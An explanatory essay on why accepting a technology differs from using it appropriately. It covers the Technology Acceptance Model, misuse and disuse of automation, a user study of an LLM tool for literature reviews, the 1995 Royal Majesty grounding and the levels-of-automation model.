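# Why accepting a new technology does not guarantee its appropriate use, and the case of autonomous systems

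## What it means to accept a technology and to use it appropriately

Accepting a technology means being willing to adopt it, whether as a person or an organisation. Researchers usually measure acceptance by asking people whether they intend to use a system, or by counting those who already do. Appropriate use means relying on a system when it does the job well enough, and not relying on it when it does not. People can accept a technology without using it appropriately. For example, a hospital may buy a diagnostic program and train its doctors to use it, and the doctors may like it but still follow its wrong readings or overrule its correct ones.

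Two groups of researchers have studied this problem, starting from opposite concerns. Specialists in information systems, who study computers in organisations, wanted to know why people left useful software unused. Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines in places such as cockpits and control rooms, had to explain why competent operators missed failures in equipment they used every day.

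The difference between acceptance and appropriate use applies to any tool, but it matters especially for an autonomous system, which selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Someone who gets a strange answer from a calculator can check it before using it. With an autonomous system, a person has to decide whether to rely on it earlier, often before anyone knows which situations it will encounter, and may learn of a mistake only from its effects.

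### The Technology Acceptance Model

The best-known account of acceptance is the Technology Acceptance Model, which attributes a person's use of a computer system to two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which the person believes the system would improve their performance at work. Perceived ease of use is the degree to which they believe using it would take no effort. These beliefs shape the person's intention to use the system, which shapes actual use.

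Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, developed and tested questionnaires to measure the two beliefs. Across two studies, 152 users rated four application programs, and Davis reduced the questionnaires to six questions for each belief. In the first study, perceived usefulness correlated more strongly with self-reported current use (0.63) than perceived ease of use did (0.45). In the second, participants predicted their own future use, and usefulness again had the stronger correlation (0.85, against 0.59 for ease of use). Davis's regression analyses also suggested that ease of use may affect use indirectly, by making a program seem more useful.

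Both measures of use in that work were self-reports. A companion study, *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989), tracked intentions and use over 14 weeks. By the end, intention and use had a correlation of 0.63, so differences in intention accounted for about 40 per cent of the differences in use. Perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in intentions. Ease of use had a small effect that faded over time, and other people's opinions had no effect.

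These are respectable results for a short questionnaire, and they suit the purpose of the research. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw hoped to help managers with "the problem of underutilized computer technology". Davis also wanted designers to be able to show prototypes to prospective users and estimate how likely they were to accept a system before an organisation installed it. For both purposes, the failure to avoid is too little use. This is a reasonable simplification for a word processor, which seldom produces a wrong answer that its user might accept.

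The assumption that people who accept a technology will use it appropriately is less reasonable for a machine that makes judgements. Neither perceived usefulness nor perceived ease of use concerns whether the system is right in a given situation. Perceived usefulness is an opinion about the system in general, and a person can hold it sincerely and consistently and still be mistaken. Even if the opinion is correct, the person still has to decide what to do on each occasion.

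Suppose that a program reads scanned invoices and gets 95 out of 100 right. Two clerks use it daily and rate it equally highly. One approves everything the program produces, so five wrong payments go out. The other has noticed that the program tends to misread handwritten figures, checks those invoices by eye, and catches four of the five errors. Both clerks would get the same score on an acceptance questionnaire. A third clerk dislikes the program and types every invoice by hand. That clerk would get a low score, but whether refusing the program is a mistake depends on how many errors hand typing produces, which the questionnaire does not measure.

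### Liking a tool and doing well with it

People's preferences and performance often agree, but not reliably, so designers cannot assume that users will come to like whatever helps them. Bailey (1993) reviewed earlier studies in which people performed well with a system they disliked, or badly with one they liked, and reported two further studies in which designers' preferences for certain interface features did not match users' measured performance. Bailey advised treating preference and performance as separate goals and testing performance directly, because a project rarely has time to optimise both.

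The same difficulty arises for whole organisations, where it is hard to measure whether an information system has succeeded. Many researchers therefore use users' evaluations of the system as a substitute. *Understanding User Evaluations of Information Systems* calls the evidence that this works "surprisingly weak", partly because user evaluation is a measurement technique rather than a single thing to be measured. A favourable rating might reflect speed, pleasant design, good support staff or correct output.

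Adoption counts have a similar limit. They record that people or firms have started using a technology, and sometimes how often they use it, but not when users should have ignored it or when they ignored it and should not have. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, notes that the use of automation had risen dramatically across society, but that operators still often relied on automated aids too much or too little. Adoption can rise while either error becomes more common.

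### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard vocabulary for these errors. They defined automation as a machine performing a function that a person used to perform, and they distinguished four ways people deal with it.

Use means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off, as when a driver turns on cruise control on an empty motorway and turns it off in heavy traffic. Misuse means relying on automation too much. It does not imply bad intent. A driver who follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign is misusing the app. Disuse means neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped, as when a tenant takes the battery out of a smoke alarm because it goes off whenever someone makes toast.

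Abuse differs from the other two errors in that designers and managers are responsible for it. It means automating a function, or imposing the automation, without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. For example, a supermarket might replace its tills with a dozen self-service machines and leave one employee to answer all their alerts and do whatever the machines cannot. Parasuraman and Riley observed that abuse can lead to the other two errors. In this case, an employee with six machines flashing at once will start to clear alerts without looking at them. Acceptance by an organisation also needs to be treated separately from acceptance by its staff, since it was the supermarket that chose the machines, not the employee.

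Misuse and disuse have different causes. Parasuraman and Riley linked misuse to monitoring failures and decision biases. They wrote that monitoring depends on the operator's workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how clearly the machine displays its state. Disuse commonly follows from false alarms, and they faulted designers for setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

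Suppose an alarm detects 99 per cent of real faults and sounds falsely in 2 per cent of checks without a fault. If one check in 1,000 involves a fault, then 100,000 checks will include 100 faults, and the alarm will catch 99 of them. It will also sound in 2 per cent of the other 99,900 checks, producing 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 20 will be genuine. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience but will still miss real faults. A designer could make the alarm less sensitive, so that it catches 90 faults in 100 and sounds falsely in only 0.1 per cent of the other checks. Nearly half of its alarms would then be genuine, but it would miss nine more faults. Which setting is safer depends on how operators respond after many false alarms, and testing the detector alone will not show that.

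Disuse can also mean refusing a technology from the outset. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) cite Zuboff's account of paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, so the mills lost some of the controllers' potential benefit.

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, treated misuse and disuse as bad choices between letting the machine do a task and doing it by hand. They found three ways to choose badly. People may not notice that they have a choice, as when a traveller queues at a desk without knowing that the airline's app could check them in. They may misjudge how well the machine or they themselves would do the task. Or they may knowingly take the worse option, as when a driver parks by hand in front of friends although the car parks better.

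Misjudgement is the error that connects this work to the Technology Acceptance Model, in which perceived usefulness is a user's estimate of how much the machine helps. Davis tested whether this estimate predicted use, whereas Beck and colleagues compared it with how much the machine actually helped. Their comparison is fair because it uses the expected outcome rather than the result on one occasion. If the first invoice clerk could not spot doubtful invoices, and typing by hand would have produced seven errors in 100, then passing everything was the better option even though five payments went wrong.

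People's estimates may also be biased in a predictable direction. *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* (Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, 2022) takes a finding from economics and psychology, that people overreact to small probabilities and underreact to large ones, and applies it to interfaces that offer suggestions or correct what a user types. The theory implies that people will overrate assistance that is seldom right and so overuse it, and underrate assistance that is nearly always right and so underuse it. If so, the same person could misuse one tool and disuse another without being generally credulous or suspicious of machines.

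### Trust and reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as nearly the same thing. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system do the work or following its output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A person may trust a lift completely and take the stairs for exercise, and a call-centre worker may doubt the software's suggested answers but read them out because the next customer is waiting. Parasuraman and Riley named trust, mental workload and risk as influences on whether operators use automation. They warned that use is difficult to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ widely.

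A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires observing what people do. To judge whether the reliance was appropriate, the observer must also know whether the machine was right. The match between trust and what the system can do is called calibration, and whether a high or low level of trust is good or bad depends on it.

Reliance can also go wrong through complacency and automation bias. Complacency is failing to monitor automation closely enough because it usually works. Automation bias is following a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or failing to act on evidence of a problem because the machine has not flagged it. A night guard who stops looking at the camera screens after months without an incident is complacent. A guard who sees a figure on the screen but does nothing because the motion detector has not gone off shows automation bias. Both have more serious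 consequences at higher levels of automation, where the machine takes over more of a decision or action, because people handle fewer of the steps themselves.

### A usable system and unchecked output

Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, an AI tool that helps researchers carry out systematic literature reviews. Their evaluation, *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, measured usability and trust in the same group of people. A systematic review surveys published research using a documented method, with a recorded search and explicit rules for which papers to include. Its authority depends on somebody having read the evidence. CoSLR uses large language models, which are AI models that produce text, to draft research questions, search terms, summaries and a final report. To keep the drafts tied to the literature, it retrieves passages from the papers the user has uploaded and includes them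 in each request to the model.

The workflow has three mandatory checkpoints, at which the researcher approves the search strategy, selects the papers, and validates the final report. The design is cautious on paper because it requires a human decision at every stage where an error would do the most damage.

Between October and November 2025, 63 people tried the system. Most were software engineering students and researchers. The team reached them through a university portal, LinkedIn and email. Participants watched a short video tutorial, worked through a simplified review on their own computers for about 15 minutes, and then answered a 33-item questionnaire. The table gives the mean ratings for seven of the items, on a 1-to-5 scale.

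| Item | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Framing or editing research questions | 3.90 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness and speed | 3.90 | 0.89 |
| Framing or editing research objectives | 3.81 | 0.76 |
| Generating the report | 3.71 | 0.81 |
| Asking questions about the papers | 3.62 | 0.89 |
| Relevance and accuracy of answers | 3.57 | 0.89 |
| Trust in output without further human checking | 3.02 | 1.11 |

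Islam and colleagues report that 27 of the 63 participants (42.9 per cent) rated the system's usability highly. On the question about trusting summaries and reports without further human checking, 22 participants (34.9 per cent) chose 4 or 5, another 22 chose the middle of the scale, and 19 (30.2 per cent) chose 1 or 2. After a quarter of an hour, then, about a third of the sample said they were inclined to trust text that nobody had verified. Non-researchers gave high trust ratings more often than researchers (43.5 per cent against 30.0 per cent), but the sample was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. In the open comments, some participants expressed the opposite attitude and asked for more and clearer checkpoints.

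Of the 63 participants, 27 found CoSLR highly usable and 22 would trust its output unchecked, but the analysis did not test whether anyone was in both groups. Since the two groups add up to fewer than 63, it is possible that nobody was. The trust question also recorded only an attitude, and nobody observed whether participants read the material at a checkpoint or clicked through it. Because the study did not measure how accurate CoSLR's reports were, it cannot show that anyone trusted the system too much. Islam and colleagues have a reasonable reply to this last point, which is that a systematic review requires verification as part of its method, however good the draft may be.

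The most serious limit is that no participant completed a full review. About three-quarters of them estimated that CoSLR would save at least 25 per cent of the usual time on this task they had not done, and the questionnaire offered no option for "no time saved". Those who expected larger savings also tended to report more trust in unchecked output, with a modest correlation of 0.30. Islam and colleagues suggest that the time question partly measured a general attitude towards AI. The other ratings could have the same problem, since a person who already favours AI may rate the system as both useful and trustworthy before having had a chance to find it wrong.

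The study is more convincing as a criticism of the checkpoints. In principle, a researcher can pass each one with a single confirmation, so a recorded approval would not establish that the researcher had read the report. Islam and colleagues suggest more demanding checks at the stages where errors have the most serious consequences, such as requiring the user to open a cited source or compare particular claims with the evidence. They have not yet tested this idea. They cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that pushed people to think before accepting a recommendation reduced over-reliance, but users rated them less useful than quicker ones. According to the Technology Acceptance Model, people who find a system less useful have a weaker intention to use it, so more demanding checks may discourage use.

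## The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995

The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They copied each position from the same satellite receiver that guided the autopilot, so the chart was not an independent check on the automatic navigation. On 10 June 1995 the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt. Repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

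The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship had grounded in international waters, outside the agency's jurisdiction, so its investigators took part in a Coast Guard inquiry and could not themselves compel testimony or records. A log printed on the bridge shows when the failure occurred, but the evidence for what the officers saw and did afterwards is mostly their own testimony.

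### From satellite positions to estimates

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June, a voyage of 677 nautical miles that normally took 41 hours. The navigator had tested his equipment and found it in "perfect" condition. Half an hour out, he compared the position from GPS, which uses satellites, with the position from Loran-C, an independent system that used radio stations on land and was less accurate far from the American coast. The two positions agreed to within about a nautical mile, which was normal near Bermuda.

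At 12:52 the GPS receiver lost its signal. The cable to its antenna lay unsecured on the roof of the bridge, where people occasionally walked, and it had pulled away from its connector. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 and was gone for good by 13:12. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position and its heading and speed. This estimate leaves out sideways drift. If a ship heads due north at 14 knots while wind and current carry it west at half a knot, after ten hours dead reckoning will correctly place it 140 miles further north but miss the five miles it has moved west. The Royal Majesty had an east-northeasterly wind and drifted west-southwest at about half a knot.

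The receiver signalled the change in four ways. It gave a one-second series of chirps, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm. It displayed the letters SOL (no satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning) for the rest of the voyage. It marked the position data it sent the autopilot as invalid. It also closed a switch that could have triggered a louder alarm elsewhere, but the installer had connected nothing to it.

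The letters were easy to miss. The screen measured 3 by 3.5 inches, and the latitude and longitude stayed in the same size and format. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) add in *On Your Watch* that the letters were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, and that the receiver stood at the back of the bridge behind a curtain. The officers did most of their work at a console in front.

The autopilot was designed to keep the ship on a route that the navigator had programmed, correcting for wind and current. This required the ship's actual position. The autopilot's software did not read the marker for invalid data, so it used the estimated position as if it had come from satellites. The estimate did not include drift, so the autopilot did not correct for it.

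As a safeguard against bad positions, the autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was doing dead reckoning too, using the same compass and speed log, the two results were essentially identical, so the alarm would have stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

The NTSB reported that the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours. It seems to have counted from the departure, because the ship grounded a little over 33 hours after the final loss of signal. Lee and See cite the accident as a case of people trusting automation when they should not, but they give the time as 24 hours, which does not fit the log.

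### The last evening

Ships bound for Boston pass Nantucket's shoals in traffic lanes marked by a line of buoys. At 16:45 on 10 June the master, who commanded the ship, telephoned the bridge to ask when the chief officer expected to see the first buoy, called BA. Two hours later an object appeared on the radar at about the expected time, bearing and distance, and exactly where the electronic map showed the buoy. The chief officer could not see it because of the glare of the setting sun. He told the master that the ship had passed the buoy and that he had detected it on radar, and the master did not ask whether he had seen it.

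It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles to the west-southwest. By then the ship had drifted nearly that far in nearly the same direction.

The second officer took over at 20:00. About half an hour later the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket. Ships in the traffic lanes are normally too far away to see them. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing more. When the master visited the bridge shortly afterwards, nobody mentioned them. The second officer never saw the next buoy, BB, but the master asked him about it twice, and both times he said he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy.

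Soon after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer again took no action. At about 22:20 the ship veered sharply and the second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond, the ship struck Rose and Crown Shoal.

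Several instruments could have revealed the error earlier. The officers normally set the depth alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but on this voyage they had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. The NTSB estimated that the usual setting might have given up to 40 minutes' warning. The second officer had one radar running, set to a range of 6 miles, although a range of 12 miles would have shown him the island.

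The simplest check on the GPS was Loran-C, which gave the correct position at the site of the grounding and showed no sign of having failed earlier. The navigator said he looked at it frequently, but the second officer said he did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because Asaf Degani, in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, puts the error at 14 miles to the southwest by 17:00. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

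### One source counted several times

The crew had accepted the technology completely. In the ship's three years of service, its officers had normally chosen GPS as the autopilot's position source. They thought it better than the other instruments and regarded Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed. The chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on this bridge. The second officer had joined only on 1 May, but he worked the same way.

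Using GPS was sensible, but the crew misused it by treating one source as if it had been checked against another. The positions marked on the chart and shown on the radar map agreed with the GPS receiver because they came from it. The master's questions about the buoys were a good check in principle, since a buoy's location does not depend on the GPS. But the chief officer had used the GPS position to help identify his buoy, and the second officer had used it in place of a sighting.

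Good past performance made this mistake more likely. An officer who compares two instruments every hour for years and never finds a serious difference will start to think that comparing them is a waste of time. The NTSB suggested that, after three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have considered a second source unnecessary. But when failures are rare, a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a receiver fails without a noticeable warning on one crossing in 1,000, a ship that makes 100 crossings a year has about a 70 per cent chance of going three and a half years without such a failure. During that time, its officers cannot tell their receiver from a perfect one.

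The officers had also seen the GPS fail in brief interruptions they called "chopping", which made the radar map jump about and usually set off the autopilot's alarm. They had worked out which mode to select, and when, to keep the map usable until the signal returned. They had therefore learned to expect a loud alarm when the position was bad. On this voyage no alarm sounded, so they had little reason to look for the small letters on the receiver. Wiener and Curry had described this pattern in 1980 as "primary/backup inversion", in which people come to depend on the backup warning and stop watching the indicator it was meant to support. Some of what looks like complacency on the bridge was a reasonable conclusion from earlier failures of a different kind.

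The equipment involved in the grounding made no large decisions. The navigator had programmed the route, the autopilot made small steering corrections to follow it, and the receiver supplied a latitude and a longitude. People can misuse a system with very little autonomy if they act on its output and have stopped checking it by any other means.

### The officers, the designers and the company

The NTSB listed four probable causes without ranking them: the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and in the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It also named inadequate international standards for training and equipment as contributing factors.

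The design problem began when Raytheon, which built the GPS receiver, and STN Atlas, which built the autopilot, made different assumptions about how the receiver would indicate that it had lost its satellites. The industry's data-exchange standard had no agreed way for such a receiver to show that it was using dead reckoning. Raytheon labelled every position as GPS data and relied on a marker to show when a position was invalid. STN Atlas expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or stop sending, so it did not program the autopilot to read the marker. Either approach could have worked if both companies had followed it. The NTSB held that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the marker anyway, since the company claimed compatibility with the standard. It also criticised Raytheon's one-second alarm and the installer's failure to connect a louder one.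 A systematic review of how each part could fail, which was usual in aerospace, would probably have exposed these faults before the ship sailed.

STN Atlas warned in its manual that if the system worked faultlessly, "it could happen that the navigator loses interest" in overseeing it. The company proposed automating the supervision as well at a later stage of development, which did not help officers using the existing version.

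Majesty Cruise Line, which owned the ship, had not bought the classroom and simulator training that STN Atlas offered, and no international rule required it to. The second officer learned the system in three weeks on board, alongside his other duties and without a checklist or an exam. The system was mostly working normally during that time, so he probably had little practice in recognising a fault. The company's written instructions told officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes but not how to do so, so an officer could comply just by reading the GPS.

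### What the officers could have known

Lützhöft and Dekker object to explaining the accident by what the officers should have done. Officers who had relied on GPS in the same way on earlier voyages had reached port safely, and their routine was called "overreliance" only after it went wrong. Lützhöft and Dekker also point to a tension in the official account, which cites research showing that people monitor automation poorly and then faults these officers for doing so. They distinguish information that was available from information that people could realistically notice at the time. The officers looked at the receiver to get the position for the chart, and they saw the position they expected.

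This defence is strong regarding the letters. The officers took about thirty hourly readings from a screen that showed SOL and DR, and they knew what the letters meant, yet all three watch officers and the master missed them. When everyone who uses a display overlooks the same warning, the display is a more likely explanation than one person's carelessness. The officers also could not reasonably have known that the autopilot ignored the marker. The NTSB accepted that they were probably unaware of the flaw in the position alarm. It also excused the second officer for not responding when fishermen who had noticed a cruise ship in an unusual place tried to radio it at about 20:42. The calls in English did not sound urgent, and they gave a position 17 miles from where he believed he was.

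The officers' failure to check the Loran-C is harder to defend. According to Degani, the GPS and Loran-C receivers were both within arm's reach of the chart table, so comparing them would have taken a few seconds. Near the American coast the officers expected the two positions to agree to within about 500 metres, and by 17:00 on the second day the difference was around fifty times that. Seafarers had long used at least two independent sources because nobody can tell in advance which one will fail, and a reasonable officer could have followed that practice without suspecting the GPS receiver. The officers should also have made the check by Beck and colleagues' standard of expected outcomes, because it took almost no effort and omitting it risked the loss of the ship. The company and the master share the blame, since neither had asked for the comparison.

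The chief officer's mistake over the buoy was understandable because the radar echo closely matched what he expected. The second officer had much more evidence that something was wrong. He knew that he had not seen the BB buoy, and his lookouts had reported lights that did not belong there. Under the guide posted on the bridge, he was supposed to call the master if a navigation mark failed to appear on time. He could have seen that he should call without knowing that the GPS had failed, but he did not. When the master telephoned him, he said that he had seen the buoy.

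## The 2000 model of automation levels, and what it says about errors

The word "automated" describes the Royal Majesty's bridge poorly, because machines did some of the jobs there and officers did the others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes describing any system more precisely, by considering separately how far the machine takes over gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision.

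The 2000 model of automation levels was intended to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far to automate them. Many people credit it with the claim that greater autonomy leaves more room for error, which simplifies a narrower argument that allows several exceptions.

### Four functions

Information acquisition means collecting raw data, as a radar does when it scans the sky. Information analysis means working something out from the data, such as how soon two aircraft will meet if they keep their present headings and speeds. Decision selection means choosing an action, and action implementation means carrying it out.

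A machine can have a different level of automation for each function. On the Royal Majesty, automation was high for acquiring and analysing position data and for steering, but low for deciding where the ship should go.

The model developed from the National Research Council's study *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), which Wickens and Parasuraman helped to edit. That study had only three scales. It treated acquiring and analysing information as one function, and it classed carrying out an action as either manual or automatic.

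The National Research Council also listed six features that raise the level of information automation. A machine can filter data, send different items to different users, and convert raw figures into more useful ones. It can accept requests in ordinary language, attach confidence estimates to its information, and compare readings from its sensors.

The last two features help a user tell when the machine is wrong. They were the weak ones on the Royal Majesty, which had small warning letters and an ineffective position alarm. A machine can therefore process a lot of information and still give its user little help in judging the result.

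### Ten levels for decisions

The model's ten levels apply mainly to decisions. Sheridan and Verplank had published an early version of the scale in 1978.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
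| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts |
| 7 | Acts automatically, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Parasuraman and colleagues illustrate the scale with a system that warns an air traffic controller when two flight paths conflict. A system that also suggests how to resolve the conflict is at level 4. At level 6 or above, it carries out its own solution unless the controller intervenes. Their example of level 7 is automatic ground collision avoidance in combat aircraft, which takes control when the pilot does not respond to a warning.

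Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when a person does nothing. At level 5 the machine waits for approval, so a controller who is busy with another aircraft may delay a good decision. At level 6 the machine goes ahead unless the controller vetoes the decision in time, so a busy controller may let a bad one through.

From level 7 upwards, the machine does not need permission, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what it tells the person afterwards. The scale therefore combines how much authority the machine has with how much the person knows. The National Research Council warned that its levels were qualitative and not intended even as a strict ranking. A designer cannot assume that a system at level 8 is twice as autonomous as one at level 4, or calculate an error rate from either number.

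### How a designer chooses a level

The design procedure starts with a function that someone proposes to automate. The designer identifies which of the four types it belongs to, chooses a provisional level, and considers how that level would affect the people who work with the system. These effects are the model's primary criteria. Parasuraman's companion article, *Designing automation for human use*, names four of them:

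- mental workload, which automation can reduce, or increase if it is awkward to operate
- situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next
- complacency
- the loss of skills that people no longer practise

The designer then applies the secondary criteria, which include the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions. The companion article also lists ease of integration with other systems. If a provisional level fails any of these criteria, the designer changes it and goes through the criteria again.

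Suppose a hospital wants to automate its drug orders. In trials, a level 4 system that suggests each order saves the pharmacists an hour a day. At level 6, where orders go out unless someone objects, the pharmacists save another ten minutes but can no longer say which drugs are running low. The primary criteria would favour level 4 or 5. The secondary criteria might then separate the orders by how much harm a mistake could do. The designer could accept a higher level for bandages, where a mistaken order only takes up cupboard space, than for an antidote, where running out could kill a patient.

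Reliability is harder to establish than this procedure may make it seem. The National Research Council describes fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. For example, a controller loses the use of radar if the antenna, the computers, the display or the controller's attention fails. The computers fail only if both the main one and its backup fail. If each computer were down one day in 100, independently of the other, both would be down one day in 10,000.

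The panel advised extreme caution with the figures from such an analysis. Engineers find it very hard to estimate how reliable people and software are, and they cannot list every possible cause of failure. For example, a construction worker once cut the power to New York's radar approach control centre with a digger, and the panel doubted that any analyst would have predicted this. The panel thought the analysis was more useful for finding out where human error would matter most.

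### The argument about errors

Parasuraman and colleagues argue that there will always be some conditions under which automation reaches a wrong decision. This can happen without any malfunction. For example, a ventilation system might open a building's windows whenever the rooms get too warm. This works as the designer intended on summer afternoons, but the system would also open the windows when the heat comes from a fire in the yard.

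Someone may then have to notice and correct the wrong decision. The main argument is that a high level of decision automation makes people worse at this in three ways.

Automation lowers operators' situation awareness, because people notice changes less readily when someone or something else makes them. A passenger who has been driven to a house ten times may still be unable to find the way there. Automation also encourages complacency, as years of reliable GPS may have done on the Royal Majesty. And it erodes skill, because people forget how to make decisions they no longer make. Together these effects produce out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity, in which people are less able to notice and repair a failure because they have not been doing or following the work.

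The 1998 panel had already given reasons to expect this in air traffic control. Its list of controllers' weaknesses begins with monitoring for rare, unexpected events, which is most of the job of supervising a reliable machine. The National Research Council also pointed out that the consequences of a failure depend on the margin between the time people have to recover and the time they need. Automation can reduce this margin in two ways. It can allow more aircraft into the same airspace, which gives controllers less time before two of them come too close, and it can leave controllers out of practice, so they need longer to respond.

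The same program could be wrong equally often whether it suggests a decision at level 4 or carries it out at level 7, so the argument does not imply that a machine with more authority makes more mistakes. The argument also applies more to some of the four functions than to others. Good automation of information can improve a person's situation awareness, and the 1998 panel recommended high levels of it if it was reliable.

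The claim that more autonomy means more room for error therefore combines three effects that a designer needs to consider separately. More of the machine's actions may take effect unchecked, people who still check its decisions may catch fewer errors, and people may recover less well from the errors that get through.

Moving a system from level 5 to level 7 produces the first effect by definition, because people no longer approve the system's actions. The other two effects depend on how people behave, so claims about them need evidence. Later experiments have tested whether people recover less well from failures at higher levels of automation.

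### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses a program to decide 200 refund claims a day, and the program gets two of them (1 per cent) wrong. If a person reviews the decisions, the number of errors that remain is the number of wrong decisions multiplied by the share of them that the reviewer misses.

Parasuraman and colleagues define the risk of a decision as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. If each wrong refund costs the shop $50, the expected daily cost is $50 times the number of remaining errors.

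| Program's error rate | Reviewer | Wrong decisions a day | Errors that remain | Expected daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Catches 80% | 2 | 0.4 | $20 |
| 1% | Catches 30% | 2 | 1.4 | $70 |
| 1% | None | 2 | 2 | $100 |
| 0.2% | None | 0.4 | 0.4 | $20 |

The shop has the same program and approval step in the first two rows, but more than three times as many errors get through in the second, entirely because the reviewer pays less attention. A manager who knew only that a person approved every refund could not tell the two cases apart.

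In the last row the shop has no reviewer, but its program makes a fifth as many errors, so no more errors get through than with the attentive reviewer. More autonomy need not mean more errors if the machine improves enough. If the shop removed the attentive reviewer while its program was still wrong 1 per cent of the time, five times as many errors would get through as before.

The first and last rows have equal costs only because every error is assumed to cost $50. Suppose that, without a reviewer, nobody at the shop follows the refunds anymore, so each mistake goes unnoticed for weeks and costs $150 to fix. The expected cost in the last row would then be $60 a day, three times the cost with the attentive reviewer, because recovery is worse even though the number of errors is the same.

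Whether a reviewer is worth having also depends on how much each error costs. The attentive reviewer prevents 1.6 errors a day, which saves $80 if each error costs $50. That is less than a day's wages in many places. If the program approved bank loans and each error cost $5,000, the same reviewer would save $8,000 a day.

Errors accumulate when a machine carries out a long task without a check between steps. If a task has 50 independent steps and the machine gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.99^50, or about 60.5 per cent, so nearly four tasks in ten would contain at least one error. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9 per cent would increase the chance of a faultless task to about 95 per cent.

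The assumption that errors are independent matters here. If certain conditions reliably lead the machine to wrong decisions, its errors will tend to occur together. Suppose that such a condition arises in one task in 100, and the machine gets every step of that task wrong but makes no errors in the other 99. Its average accuracy per step is still 99 per cent. The average does not show a designer whether errors are spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few, and a reviewer who checks a few tasks at random could easily miss the bad one.

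### When high automation is acceptable

Parasuraman and colleagues allow high levels of decision automation when the risk is low, because out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity then does little harm even if the automation fails completely. Asking people to make all the minor decisions could also leave them too busy for the important ones. The National Research Council's example of a low-risk decision is passing responsibility for an aircraft from one controller to the next, which has predictable consequences. The consequences of an instruction to the aircraft itself are less predictable, since the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply.

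High automation is also justified when a person could not respond in time. If sensors in a nuclear reactor detect certain serious faults, the control rods drop into the core without waiting for an operator. Collision avoidance in fighter aircraft is automated for the same reason. A high-risk decision can therefore still be a good candidate for automation if a person would act too late.

The remaining exception covers systems in which nobody has to take over after a failure, where even level 10 may be suitable. Whether it is suitable depends mainly on whether the machine can reach a safe state by itself. A lift that detects a fault can stop and wait for a technician, and its passengers do not need to know how to operate it. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so a designer who removes the pilot must provide some other way to land it.

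If a person is expected to take over, Parasuraman and colleagues say the designer must show that a high level of decision automation will not cause the complacency, loss of awareness and loss of skill that they describe. This standard is demanding because ordinary testing establishes how well the machine works, but the designer must also test people who have used it long enough to become complacent or forget their skills.

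The National Research Council's 1998 panel had set a more definite limit for air traffic control. It recommended high decision automation for tasks with little uncertainty and risk. For riskier tasks, it advised against going beyond level 4, at which the system suggests a preferred option. It also recommended that recovery should not depend on skills that people are likely to lose.

### What an "accept" button lets through

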